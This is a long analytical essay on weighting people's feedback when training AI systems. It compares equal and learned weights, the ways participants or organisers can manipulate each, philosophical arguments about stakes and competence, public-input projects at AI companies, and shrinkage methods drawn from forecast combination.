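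Majority voting can treat people equally by giving each person one vote, and random dictatorship can do so by giving each person the same chance of being drawn. But in the Pell Grant example, majority voting would always choose what the 80 percent prefer. Random dictatorship would follow the other 20 percent a fifth of the time, but in the ten-person example it would never pick the shared second choice. Other researchers tolerate some lying and limit its effect, as Kim and colleagues do with their proportional rule.

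### Gaining weight by siding with the majority

Learned weights give people another reason to misreport, because weight can bring influence or pay. Hao and Duan study a platform that asks workers factual questions, such as whether a road is congested, and later gets the answers from road sensors. Each worker reports a probability, and the platform averages the reports using learned weights. Each worker tries to maximise their own total weight over many rounds.

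One way to set the weights is to estimate each worker's accuracy from their agreement with the others, as the Dawid–Skene procedure does. Hao and Duan prove that this rewards workers for siding with the majority. Suppose five workers each start with an assumed accuracy of 70 percent, and four of them say that the road is congested. The method calculates a 99 percent chance that the fifth worker is right if they agree, and a 7 percent chance if they disagree. With a neutral prior, their new weight is 0.66 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Neither weight depends on the actual traffic, so a worker looking at an empty road still gets a higher weight by calling it congested.

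Hao and Duan also measure the platform's regret, meaning its total squared error minus that of the best single worker. In one case they construct, one worker is always right and all the others always give the same wrong answer. The method can end up putting its weight on the majority, and the average regret per round then stays at 1 however long the platform runs. This case is extreme, because the method is designed for workers who are usually right, but the incentive to side with the majority doesn't depend on such a case.

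Checking reports against the truth isn't enough by itself to make people honest. A common method called Hedge multiplies each worker's weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η sets how fast the weights change. A worker who believes there is a 70 percent chance of congestion does best by reporting about 81 percent when η is 1, and about 71 percent when η is 0.1. Hao and Duan's own rule removes this incentive:

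new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If a worker believes the probability is q and reports r, their expected squared error is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when r equals q. Their expected weight falls in proportion to this error, so reporting honestly maximises their expected weight. Under Hedge, the weight falls exponentially with the error instead, so workers can raise their expected weight by exaggerating.

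Hao and Duan prove that with N workers and T rounds, their rule's total regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With five workers, this bound is about 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. The median can't match this, because it never gives extra weight to the most accurate worker. In tests that trained small language models to tell whether a wireless channel was busy, their rule performed best, followed by the median.

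The rule needs someone to verify the answers later. It can tolerate occasional mistakes in verification, but Hao and Duan point out that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have nothing like road sensors to check answers against. Questions about values have no verifiable answer of this kind. If a developer used the majority's opinion instead, a worker would do best to report their estimate of how likely the majority is to say yes, and the rule would again reward people for following the majority.

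The proof also assumes that workers want weight for its own sake. A worker who wants the model to take a particular position could answer factual questions honestly for months, then use the accumulated weight on the one contested question they care about. Keeping separate weights for factual and contested questions would prevent this.

Developers could pay people for honesty instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes payment schemes that can encourage truthful answers to subjective questions when nobody can immediately check the truth. In one of them, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict what others will say, and they earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Such payments work only on people who care more about the money than about what the model does. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments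 impractical in many real applications.

### Gaining weight by appearing badly served

A rule that favours badly served groups creates the opposite incentive, because a group gains weight by looking dissatisfied. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for whichever group has the lowest reward. In their example, person 1 again cares only about detail, and person 2 now cares equally about detail and caution. If both report honestly, the lowest reward is 0.5 for answer a and 0.375 for answer b, so a wins. If person 1 pretends to dislike caution, their reported reward for a falls to 0. Answer b then has the higher lowest reward and wins, which raises person 1's true reward to 0.75 and lowers person 2's from 0.5 to 0.375.

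APPA's formula suggests a simpler lie, in which a group subtracts 0.3 from every score it sends to the server. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical groups, A, B and C, with running averages of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The weights are calculated, not measured in an experiment, and apply once the running averages have adjusted.

| Groups that understate their scores | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
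|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| A | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| A and B | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| A, B and C | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The lie does A almost no harm, because lowering all of A's scores by the same amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The running average slows the change but doesn't stop it, and A's weight has already reached 0.43 after five rounds. If C stays honest while the others lie, the group the rule was meant to protect ends up with the least weight. If all three lie by the same amount, the original weights return. With equal weights, the lie would have no effect, because every answer's total would fall by the same amount.

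APPA's server would have trouble detecting this because it receives only the scores. The experiments were less exposed because Srewa and colleagues calculated the scores from predicted survey answers, so a group would have had to distort its answers to the original survey.

### False membership and duplicate accounts

People can also lie about who they are. Suppose 100 people take part, with 60 in group A, 30 in B and 10 in C, and each group has equal weight. A member of C then has six times the influence of a member of A. Suppose policy Y beats policy X when everyone reports their group truthfully. If 11 members of A who prefer X claim to belong to C, they outnumber C's 10 real members and X wins. Crowdworkers who lie about their background to qualify for a task could also lie to gain influence.

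Equal weight per person makes this lie useless, but it gives people a reason to sign up more than once. In the same example, X wins when every person counts equally, but Y wins if the ten members of C open 11 extra accounts between them. With equal weight per group, those accounts would have no effect, because C's average score and weight would stay the same.

Duplicate accounts do more harm when the weights come from agreement than when they are equal. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Cleo preferred blunt answers, Dan and Eve preferred tactful ones, and the Dawid–Skene procedure reduced Dan and Eve's weights to zero. If Dan opens two more accounts and answers the same way from each, the tactful side has four votes to three. The procedure then treats the tactful answers as correct and reduces the weights of Ana, Ben and Cleo to zero. With equal weights, the tactful side would also win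 the vote, but Ana, Ben and Cleo would keep three sevenths of the total weight.

Duplicate accounts can shift the median too. If the person who wants a caution level of 30 opens two extra accounts, the median falls from 50 to 40. Strategyproofness means that no one on a fixed list of people can gain by misreporting their preferences, so a developer has to check separately that the people on the list are real and distinct.

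### Choosing who judges what

An organiser can steer a model even when every participant is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies this in projects where each person has time to judge only some of the items. The organiser uses people's past judgments to decide who judges which item. Each person still makes the same number of judgments, each item still gets the same number of judges, and the organiser still meets any demographic quotas for an item's judges.

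For example, suppose Alice calls 70 percent of health answers unsafe but only 30 percent of political ones, and Bob does the reverse. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob a health answer, each answer has a 30 percent chance of being labelled unsafe. Swapping the two tasks raises both chances to 70 percent. The organiser gains nothing by reassigning someone who is equally harsh on every topic, because that person is just as likely to call one answer unsafe as another.

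Liu and colleagues tested the idea on recorded judgments of chatbot safety. They trained a 2-billion-parameter language model to predict these judgments, using only those that the organiser's assignments selected, and measured how often it flagged new answers as unsafe. They compared this rate with the average for six models trained on neutral assignments, which ignored people's past judgments.

| Design | People | Judgments per person | Change in share flagged, percentage points | 95% interval |
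|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, fewer items | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, more items | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The 63-point effect is real but unusual. It comes from one split of one dataset, and another split of the same data gave 5 points. A second language model showed a similar contrast, with increases of 37 and 2.4 points. In the last design, the interval includes zero, and models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on 13 percent of decisions. So with few judges per item, even a neutral assignment of judges to items can change the model's decisions.

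The organiser can also push the model's ratings in either direction. In a second test, 48 people had rated how hazardous driving videos looked. Steering the assignments raised the trained model's ratings by 3.6 points out of 100 or lowered them by 3.5. The gap between the two steered models grew as the organiser knew more about each person, from 2.3 points with 16 past ratings linked to each person to 7.0 points with 288.

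Liu and colleagues tested a partial remedy. A public rule that ignores people's judgments makes half of the assignments, and the organiser makes the rest. This kept every judgment and reduced the gap between the two steered models from 7.0 to 2.8 points, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with another image model. They also tried fixing how many items of each kind a person judges, which reduced the gap for the videos but showed no clear benefit for chatbot answers. They recommend that auditors examine how the organiser assigned people and what information was available, as well as how much each person contributed.

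In each of these designs, the organiser chose which items each person judged, and a person has no direct weight on an item they never judge. An auditor who only counted judgments would have found nothing wrong, because everyone supplied the same number and so had equal weight overall.

### Choosing who counts

Organisers have even more power when they decide who takes part. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) separates three decisions: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A dishonest designer could include only allies, ask loaded questions or draw group boundaries to get a preferred outcome, as when splitting group A into four made policy X win.

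Outsiders can also change the result by changing the population or its values. Baum's most extreme example is an actor who kills everyone with opposing values. An AI system that follows the combined values of everyone alive would then follow the killer's values, even if it gave every survivor equal weight. Baum adds that some ways of changing people's values are good, such as teaching ethics. Distinguishing good influence from bad requires an ethical standard that doesn't come from the combined values, because the influence has already changed them.

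### Comparing equal and learned weights

The table compares four ways of setting weights when the developer adds up the weighted scores.

| Attack | Equal weight per person | Equal weight per group | Weights from agreement | Weights favouring badly served groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating a preference | Works, but one person has little effect in a large group | Works, especially in a small group | Works, but may cost the liar weight | Works |
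| Siding with the majority to gain weight | No effect | No effect | Works | No effect |
| Understating satisfaction with every answer | No effect | No effect | No effect | Works |
| Opening duplicate accounts | Works | Works only if it changes a group's average | Works, and can remove opponents' weight | Works only if it changes a group's average |
| Claiming to belong to another group | No effect | Works | No effect | Works |
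| Splitting or merging groups | No effect | Works | No effect | Works |
| Choosing who judges what | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Giving each person equal weight prevents the most attacks. Its main extra weakness is duplicate accounts, which identity checks can make harder to exploit. Equal weight doesn't prevent manipulation by an organiser who controls the assignments, or by people who exaggerate their scores, since the effect of exaggeration depends on how the developer combines them.

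Learned weights can also make one participant much more valuable to an attacker. In a simulation of Hao and Duan's rule with five workers, the most accurate worker ended up with more than 90 percent of the weight, compared with 20 percent under equal weights. Anyone who bribed that worker or took over their account would control most of the result. On questions about traffic, the sensors would expose the false reports and the worker's weight would start to fall, but on a question of values, the developer would have no later answer to reveal the change.

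## Who may set the weights

On questions of value, no later answer can show that a weight was wrong, so people who lose a decision need some other reason to accept it. Equal weight per person has a familiar justification:

1. The system affects everyone in the count.
2. They have equal standing, so nobody's interests matter more because of who they are.
3. No ranking of them by importance is acceptable to all of them.
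4. Therefore nobody should count for more than anyone else.

According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely regard giving each person's opinion equal weight as the defining feature of democracy. The second premise here is the political scientist Robert Dahl's judgement, quoted in the paper, that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth".

The first two premises don't justify equal weights on their own, because people with equal standing can still differ in how much a decision affects them, how much they know about it and how well off they already are. Philosophers have used each of these differences to argue for unequal weights. The case for equal weights therefore depends on the third premise, that people could reasonably reject any ranking based on such differences.

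### Weighting people by their stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, agree that everyone deserves equal respect but deny that this always requires equal power. They propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, which they consider a reasonable assumption for general elections. When stakes are very unequal, equal power lets people who are hardly affected overrule those with a lot to lose.

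The principle also implies that everyone with something at stake should have some power, which would include people who are affected by an AI system but never rated its answers.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey support their view with a theorem about votes between two options, x and y. Each person votes for the option that serves them better, and person i's vote has the weight

|f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|

where I_i measures how well an option serves person i's interests. The function f can rise more slowly as people become better off, so that the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. An option wins when its supporters' total gain, measured by f, is larger than its opponents' total loss. The winner is therefore always the option with the higher sum of f over everyone, and majorities can't go round in a circle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x.

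Suppose 100 people vote on policies X and Y from the public-service example. The 60 members of group A score X at 0.8 and Y at 0.6, the 30 members of B are indifferent, and the 10 members of C score X at 0.1 and Y at 0.7.

| Weight of each vote | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | X |
| Difference between the person's two scores | 12 | 6 | X |
| Difference between the logarithms of the two scores | 17.3 | 19.5 | Y |

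In the second row, each member of C counts three times as much as each member of A. In the third row, which gives priority to badly off people, each member of C counts nearly seven times as much, and Y wins. The theorem works with either function, so someone has to decide how much priority badly off people should get.

The second row also shows that this view conflicts less with equal weights than it first seems. Adding up everyone's scores with equal weight gives the same result, because a person with more at stake has a larger gap between their scores. A developer who also raised that person's weight would count the stake twice. Weighting by stakes does conflict with giving everyone one vote, and with rescaling everyone's scores to the same range for each decision. In the Pell Grant example, the poorer 20 percent of students would win if each had more than four times as much at stake as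 each richer student, but they would lose if everyone had one vote.

However, stakes are hard to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't count strong feelings as a stake, and they think measuring interests properly requires a theory of social justice. The stakes also have to be measured separately for every pair of options. They say we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who knew all the stakes would already know the best option and wouldn't need a vote.

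Angell and Huseby also support unequal votes, but in *The All Affected Principle* they argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting them faces serious objections, and they defend a different formula. This disagreement supports the third premise, at least for a general-purpose assistant whose answers affect different people on different days. It supports the premise less strongly for a narrow decision, such as how an assistant should describe images to blind users, because most people would agree about who has the most at stake.

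### Weighting people by competence

John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes each because he thought they understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defended the more general idea that political power should depend on competence. He argues that a vote is power over other people, who have a right not to be subjected to incompetent decisions.

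The philosopher David Estlund had answered Mill's version of the argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argued that knowing better doesn't by itself entitle someone to rule. Any test for picking out wiser voters is also open to reasonable objection, because the people who pass it may share biases that nobody has noticed. Brennan can reply that equal power needs a justification too, but equal weights at least don't require anyone to accept an official judgement that their neighbours are wiser.

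Brighouse and Fleurbaey also reject Mill's scheme. They argue that technical knowledge helps people judge whether a policy will achieve its goals, but doesn't give them a right to represent others' interests or make them more likely to advance them. Experts should influence a decision by persuading voters. Extra weight for the better informed may be acceptable, however, when people all want the same thing and differ only in how much they know, as when developers weight annotators by their accuracy on factual questions.

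Brighouse and Fleurbaey follow Estlund in asking whether a measure of moral competence is publicly defensible. They accept a minimum threshold, such as an age limit for voting, but treat everyone above it equally. Developers already use thresholds when they exclude annotators who fail attention checks. Developers can explain these checks to anyone, and the checks don't depend on the annotator's values.

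Weights based on agreement are much harder to defend in public. In the earlier example, the Dawid–Skene procedure reduced Dan's and Eve's weights to zero because three other people preferred blunt answers. To justify that on a question of values, the developer would have to tell Dan and Eve that their values were mistaken.

### Extra weight for disadvantaged groups

Giving everyone in a population equal weight sometimes requires giving survey respondents unequal weights. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI, aiming for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of size. It then weighted their answers to match the US population by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. A respondent from California had a much larger weight than one from Wyoming, because each Californian respondent represented many more people.

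Giving a group more weight than its share of the population needs a further argument. One is that a gain matters more to people who are badly off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey express this through f, which depends on each person's own situation. A poor member of a prosperous group therefore gets priority too, and nobody has to decide which groups are disadvantaged. APPA gives priority to whole groups, so someone the model serves badly may get no priority if it serves the rest of their group well.

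Another argument concerns minorities that always lose. Suppose 60 percent of people want one kind of answer on every question and 40 percent want the opposite just as strongly. If the developer always picks the answer with the higher total, the minority loses every time. Giving minority members more weight changes nothing until each counts 1.5 times as much as a majority member. Above that weight the minority always wins, so no fixed weight lets the two sides share the results.

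If strength of feeling varies, the minority sometimes wins even when everyone's scores get equal weight. It wins whenever its members have more than 1.5 times as much at stake as members of the majority. The case for giving the minority extra weight is therefore strongest when the scores don't reflect those stakes, for example because the developer has reduced everyone's preferences to a vote.

### Letting participants set the weights

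People may find unequal weights easier to accept if they had an equal say in setting them. A company, by contrast, could impose equal weights without asking anyone. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a rare case in which participants set one another's weights.

They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose where to send each donation, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients instead, which meant balancing the needs of poorer areas against longer drives for volunteers.

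Participants each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and the researchers fitted a model to their choices. Some participants also wrote their own scoring rule. Of the 15 people who compared the two, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. One of the five chose his rule even though it predicted 76 percent of his answers to new questions and the fitted model predicted 90 percent. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his answers to individual cases.

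For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues asked participants whether all the groups should count equally. All but one said that a group's weight should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the weights the participants proposed and divided each group's votes evenly among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of votes set by participants | Votes per model, out of 100 | Share if every model counted equally |
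|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 | 13% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 | 26% |

Each staff member ended up with more than eight times the influence of each donor. Thirteen of 15 participants gave staff the most weight, because staff run the service and know the most about it. Fourteen ranked donors last or joint last, and the donors agreed, since their involvement ends once the food leaves the building. The participants thus weighted one another partly by competence and partly by how much each had at stake.

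This counts against the third premise, because almost everyone in a small organisation with clear roles can accept the same ranking. The evidence is limited, though, since the charity recruited donors, recipients and volunteers by emailing its own contacts, who may have been unusually willing to defer to its staff. Users of a chatbot have no comparable roles. The weights were also a plain average of the participants' proposals, so the method still weighted people equally when setting them.

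The people who ate the food had no say at either stage. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the service worked, and that the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow such trustees, but mainly for people who can't represent themselves, such as young children.

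All the participants said the process made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. But one volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff put little weight on poverty, income and access to food. She still called the algorithm fair because people had built it together.

In a test on 1,760 past donations, the algorithm distributed food more evenly than the staff had. On an inequality index where 0 is perfectly equal and 100 means one organisation gets everything, it scored 42, compared with 68 for the staff. It also sent more food to poorer areas and reduced the median distance from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Lee and colleagues compared it only with the staff's decisions and with random choice, so equal weights might have done just as well. Every group's average model favoured needier organisations, so poorer areas could benefit without extra votes for their representatives.

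Participants can also set weights on values instead of people. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for deciding which projects to fund, in which committee members distribute points among broad aims. The totals determine how much of a shared virtual budget goes to each aim. Afterwards, everyone gets a receipt showing how their share was spent, so people whose favourite project lost can see what effect their votes had.

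### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) says the sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on existing rules or added their own. Axios reported in *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) that the results became 75 principles, which Anthropic compared with 58 it already had. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how developers can train a language model to follow such a list. Giving participants equal votes does not give them control over how organisers turn thousands of votes into 75 principles.

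Anthropic now describes *Claude's Constitution*, the document that guides the training of its main models, as an account of its own intentions. Many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026), the company reported on discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Discussions like these can influence a company by giving it reasons, a kind of influence Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider legitimate, but the participants don't get a vote.

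OpenAI has also kept control of the final decision. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that the company agreed to consider and respond to the results of a 2023 exercise in which 1,000 Americans ranked statements about AI safety. In the 2025 study, OpenAI compared participants' rankings of chatbot answers with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed about 80 percent of the time with a model that applied the Spec. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

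OpenAI's account of that study gives no formula for weighting people. A later post on the company's alignment blog, which draws on the same participants, does. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, asked them to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. Each person rated six criteria and could add others, which only they rated. An answer's score adds up the criteria it meets, and each criterion contributes

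average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

before the researchers put the total on a common scale. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 also contributes 10. Changing that person's rating by one point changes the score eight times as much as a one-point change from any of the 16. The rule gives more weight to criteria with more raters, yet people who write their own criteria can have more influence than people who don't.

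Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. They acknowledge that it often reflects participants' dominant views. In a follow-up study with 982 people, the full and short versions each put about three quarters of answer pairs in the same order as the crowd. The researchers found the crowd's order by averaging everyone's rankings, so this result doesn't show that the short version served minorities as well as the full one did.

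*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes OpenAI's most recent revision of the Model Spec, from October 2026, which organises the document around five values. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback.

AI companies may find it hard to persuade people to accept weights the companies set. In Anthropic's survey, conducted in late 2025, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 20 percent trusted the federal government and 43 percent trusted independent experts. The question was about institutions in general, so the results don't show whether people would prefer equal or learned weights. But they suggest that people might be more willing to accept the same weights if independent experts set them.

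### Weights for seven stakeholder groups

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a formula that combines competence and stakes. It sets the influence of seven groups, including technical experts, industry and affected communities, on a score for how severely an AI incident harms democracy. Each group proposes how much different risks should matter, and the formula then decides how much each group counts:

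u_k = α_k × log-likelihood_k + β_k × expertise_k + γ_k × impact_k

weight of group k = e^(u_k) / Σ e^(u_j), adding over all seven groups

The log-likelihood measures how well the fitted risk model matches group k. Its coefficient α is 1 for every group, while β ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and γ from 0.8 to 2.0, with the highest value for affected communities.

Suppose technical experts score 0.9 for expertise and 0.2 for impact, affected communities score 0.2 and 0.9, and their log-likelihoods are equal. If the coefficients on expertise and impact are 1.5 and 0.8 for the experts and 0.5 and 2.0 for the communities, the communities get about 1.5 times the experts' weight. If the communities' impact coefficient, γ, is 1.0, which is still within the proposed range, they get only 0.6 times the experts' weight. Which group gets more weight therefore depends on a coefficient that the designers choose.

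The log-likelihood could matter even more. If expertise and impact are scored from 0 to 1, together they can add at most 3.5 to u_k. With a lot of data, log-likelihoods can differ by far more than that, and most of the weight would then go to whichever groups best matched the model.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia see the formula's political content as an advantage because it makes trade-offs explicit and open to challenge. They also admit that it may overlook power imbalances and strategic manipulation, and that they have no clear method for choosing legitimate community representatives. The main text includes international partners among the groups, but the appendix replaces them with regulatory bodies. If the groups can't resolve a serious disagreement, the most protective assessment from directly affected communities prevails regardless of the weights.

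### Explaining and challenging the weights

People affected by a set of weights might reasonably want to see them in advance, understand why they lost, challenge the result and have mistakes corrected.

| Requirement | Equal weight per person | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publish beforehand | The rule and the numbers | The rule, but usually not the numbers |
| Explain to someone who lost | "You counted the same as everyone else" | Depends on what the weights measure |
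| Challenge | Who took part, what they were asked and how their answers were scored | The same choices, plus the data and the estimation method |
| Correct | Fix the list of people and count again | Fix the data and estimate everyone's weight again |

Equal weights have a clear advantage on the first requirement. Before anyone rates an answer, a developer can announce that each of N people will have a weight of 1/N. If people's new ratings affect learned weights, the developer can publish only the formula in advance.

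Some learned weights are still easy to explain. A developer using APPA could tell group A that its weight is 0.09 because the model already serves it well, with an average score of 0.8 compared with 0.6 for group C. A's members might disagree, but they could evaluate the reason. People would find it much harder to accept a low weight given because they disagree with most others. Equal weights are the easiest to explain, though a group that is always in the minority may find the explanation less convincing each time it loses.

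To challenge a decision, people need a record of how the developer made it. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps projects that involve the public in AI, finds them unevenly documented. It proposes a public database in which people can attach corrections and disputes to a project's record. Such a database would help people challenge both equal and learned weights, but anyone challenging a learned weight may also need to see other people's ratings, which the developer may have promised to keep private.

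Adaptive weights can correct some problems before anyone complains. If the model starts to serve a group badly, that group's weight rises automatically, whereas equal weights stay the same until someone changes the rule. But raising one group's weight lowers the others', so a group that made no mistake may lose a decision it had won.

Critics can fairly say that equal weights only look neutral, because somebody chose the population, the groups and the questions before anyone counted a vote. OpenAI, for example, selected the prompts in its 2025 study and required participants to read English. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* says that some of the teams it funded reported that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave. Giving everyone in such a sample equal weight preserves that bias.

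Learned weights depend on the same choice of people and questions as equal weights, and they require further choices. APPA, for example, requires choosing the groups, a temperature, an update rate and a threshold for returning to equal weights. Learned weights can sometimes compensate for a lopsided sample, but so can fixed weights based on census figures, which outsiders can check. Neither can make up for leaving out a whole group or never asking about an issue.

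## Rules between equal and fully learned weights

Developers who don't want to rely completely on learned weights can limit how much the data influences the weights. They can also fix the weights and use the data only to measure people's preferences more accurately.

### Shrinking learned weights towards equal ones

Shrinkage mixes equal weights with learned ones:

w_i = (1 − λ)/n + λŵ_i

Here ŵ_i is the learned weight of group i, n is the number of groups, and λ ranges from 0 (equal weights) to 1 (fully learned weights). Suppose the learned weights for groups A, B and C in the public-service example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

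| λ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.308 | 0.158 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Policy X overtakes policy Y when λ passes about 0.69.

Shrinkage multiplies every estimation error by λ, so a low λ makes the weights more stable. But if the best weights are unequal, it also moves the weights away from them. Forecasters can calculate the best balance. Let d be the relative loss from averaging and v the relative loss from estimating the weights, which is about (m − 1)/T for m forecasters and T past outcomes. If the estimated weights are right on average, the expected loss is

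(1 − λ)² d + λ² v

which is smallest when λ = d/(d + v). With 5 forecasters and 40 outcomes, v is 10 percent. If d is 5 percent, the best λ is one third and the expected loss is 3.3 percent, which is lower than with either equal or fully fitted weights.

In practice, nobody knows d exactly. Stock and Watson used a simpler rule based on sample size, roughly λ = 1 − κm/(T − m), with a minimum of zero. With 5 forecasters and 40 outcomes, λ is 0.86 if κ is 1 and 0.57 if κ is 3. Whoever combines the forecasts has to choose κ. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* derives the λ that minimises expected squared error. In tests on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the resulting weights beat both equal and fitted ones if the forecasters' errors met certain assumptions. However, the paper shows that real errors are likely to violate assumptions that theorists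 commonly make.

*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* shows that equal weights are optimal if the variance of a forecaster's errors plus their covariances with everyone else's errors gives the same total for every forecaster. The paper also calculates λ from past errors and tests the method on US stock returns from 1996 to 2019. For forecasts one month ahead, the best λ was usually close to zero, and the shrunken weights could beat a simple benchmark even when neither equal nor fitted weights did. For forecasts 12 and 24 months ahead, fitted weights did best.

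Other tests found less benefit. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, studied 23 forecasters of euro-area growth, using at most 20 past outcomes at a time. That is too few to fit 23 weights by ordinary regression, so they added a penalty for moving away from equal weights. Even when they chose the penalty with hindsight, the best one was strong enough to produce a plain average, with a typical error of 1.50. Averaging only about three of the forecasters reduced the error to 1.40, though a difference that size could be luck (p = 0.15). Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tried shrinkage and many other methods on the same survey, and few of them beat the plain average for growth or unemployment.

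Forecasters must also choose what to shrink weights towards. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) compares shrinking them towards zero with shrinking them towards a plain average. When combining preferences, a developer could shrink towards equal weight per group or per person. If A, B and C again make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of the population, shrinking the learned weights towards equal weight per person would change nothing, and X would win at every λ.

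### Choosing λ without a criterion

A developer who combines preferences can measure how noisy the learned weights are by resampling, but can't measure d without a criterion. The formula that *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* uses to calculate λ shows what is missing:

combined error = Σ w_i × (error of i) − Σ w_i w_j × (mean squared difference between i and j)

The second sum includes each pair of people once. A developer can calculate it from people's scores, because it only compares people with one another. The first sum requires each person's squared error against an observed outcome, and a preference has no such error.

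Leaving out d, which can't be measured, and minimising only λ²v doesn't help either, because λ²v is always smallest when λ is 0. Any other fixed weights would be just as stable as equal weights.

Choosing λ is therefore a policy decision about how much the data should determine people's influence. A developer could use the largest λ at which the winning answer changes in fewer than 5 percent of samples, but someone would still have to choose the 5 percent threshold. The data can determine the best λ only if the weights estimate something checkable, such as population shares, and someone would still have to decide to use population shares as weights.

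Shrinkage can still be a reasonable compromise. With three groups and λ at 0.25, every group's weight stays between 0.25 and 0.50, whatever the data. This also limits manipulation. In the earlier example, group A raised its weight from 0.09 to 0.67 by understating its satisfaction. With λ at 0.25, the same lie would raise it only from 0.27 to 0.42. A developer can publish λ and the guaranteed minimum in advance, but people still have to trust the estimates behind the rest of their weight.

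### Letting the data choose between averaging and fitting

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that forecasters often use a method with the wrong aim. Sometimes one forecaster is about as good as any combination, so the method should try to match that forecaster. At other times, each forecaster knows something different, and a combination can beat them all. Since it is often hard to tell which is the case, they propose a method with two steps:

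1. Make three combined forecasts: a plain average, a regression, and one from an algorithm called AFTER, which aims to match the best individual forecaster.
2. Use AFTER again to combine these three according to their past accuracy.

If forecast errors stay within certain limits, the method's average squared error is at most slightly higher than that of the plain average, the regression or the best individual forecaster, whichever is lowest. The excess shrinks towards zero as outcomes accumulate, but the proof doesn't show how many are enough. Qian and colleagues tested the method on US forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from 1968 to 1990. Regression's squared error was 1.64 to 2.17 times that of a plain average, while the two-step method's was 0.90 to 1.03 times that of a plain average.

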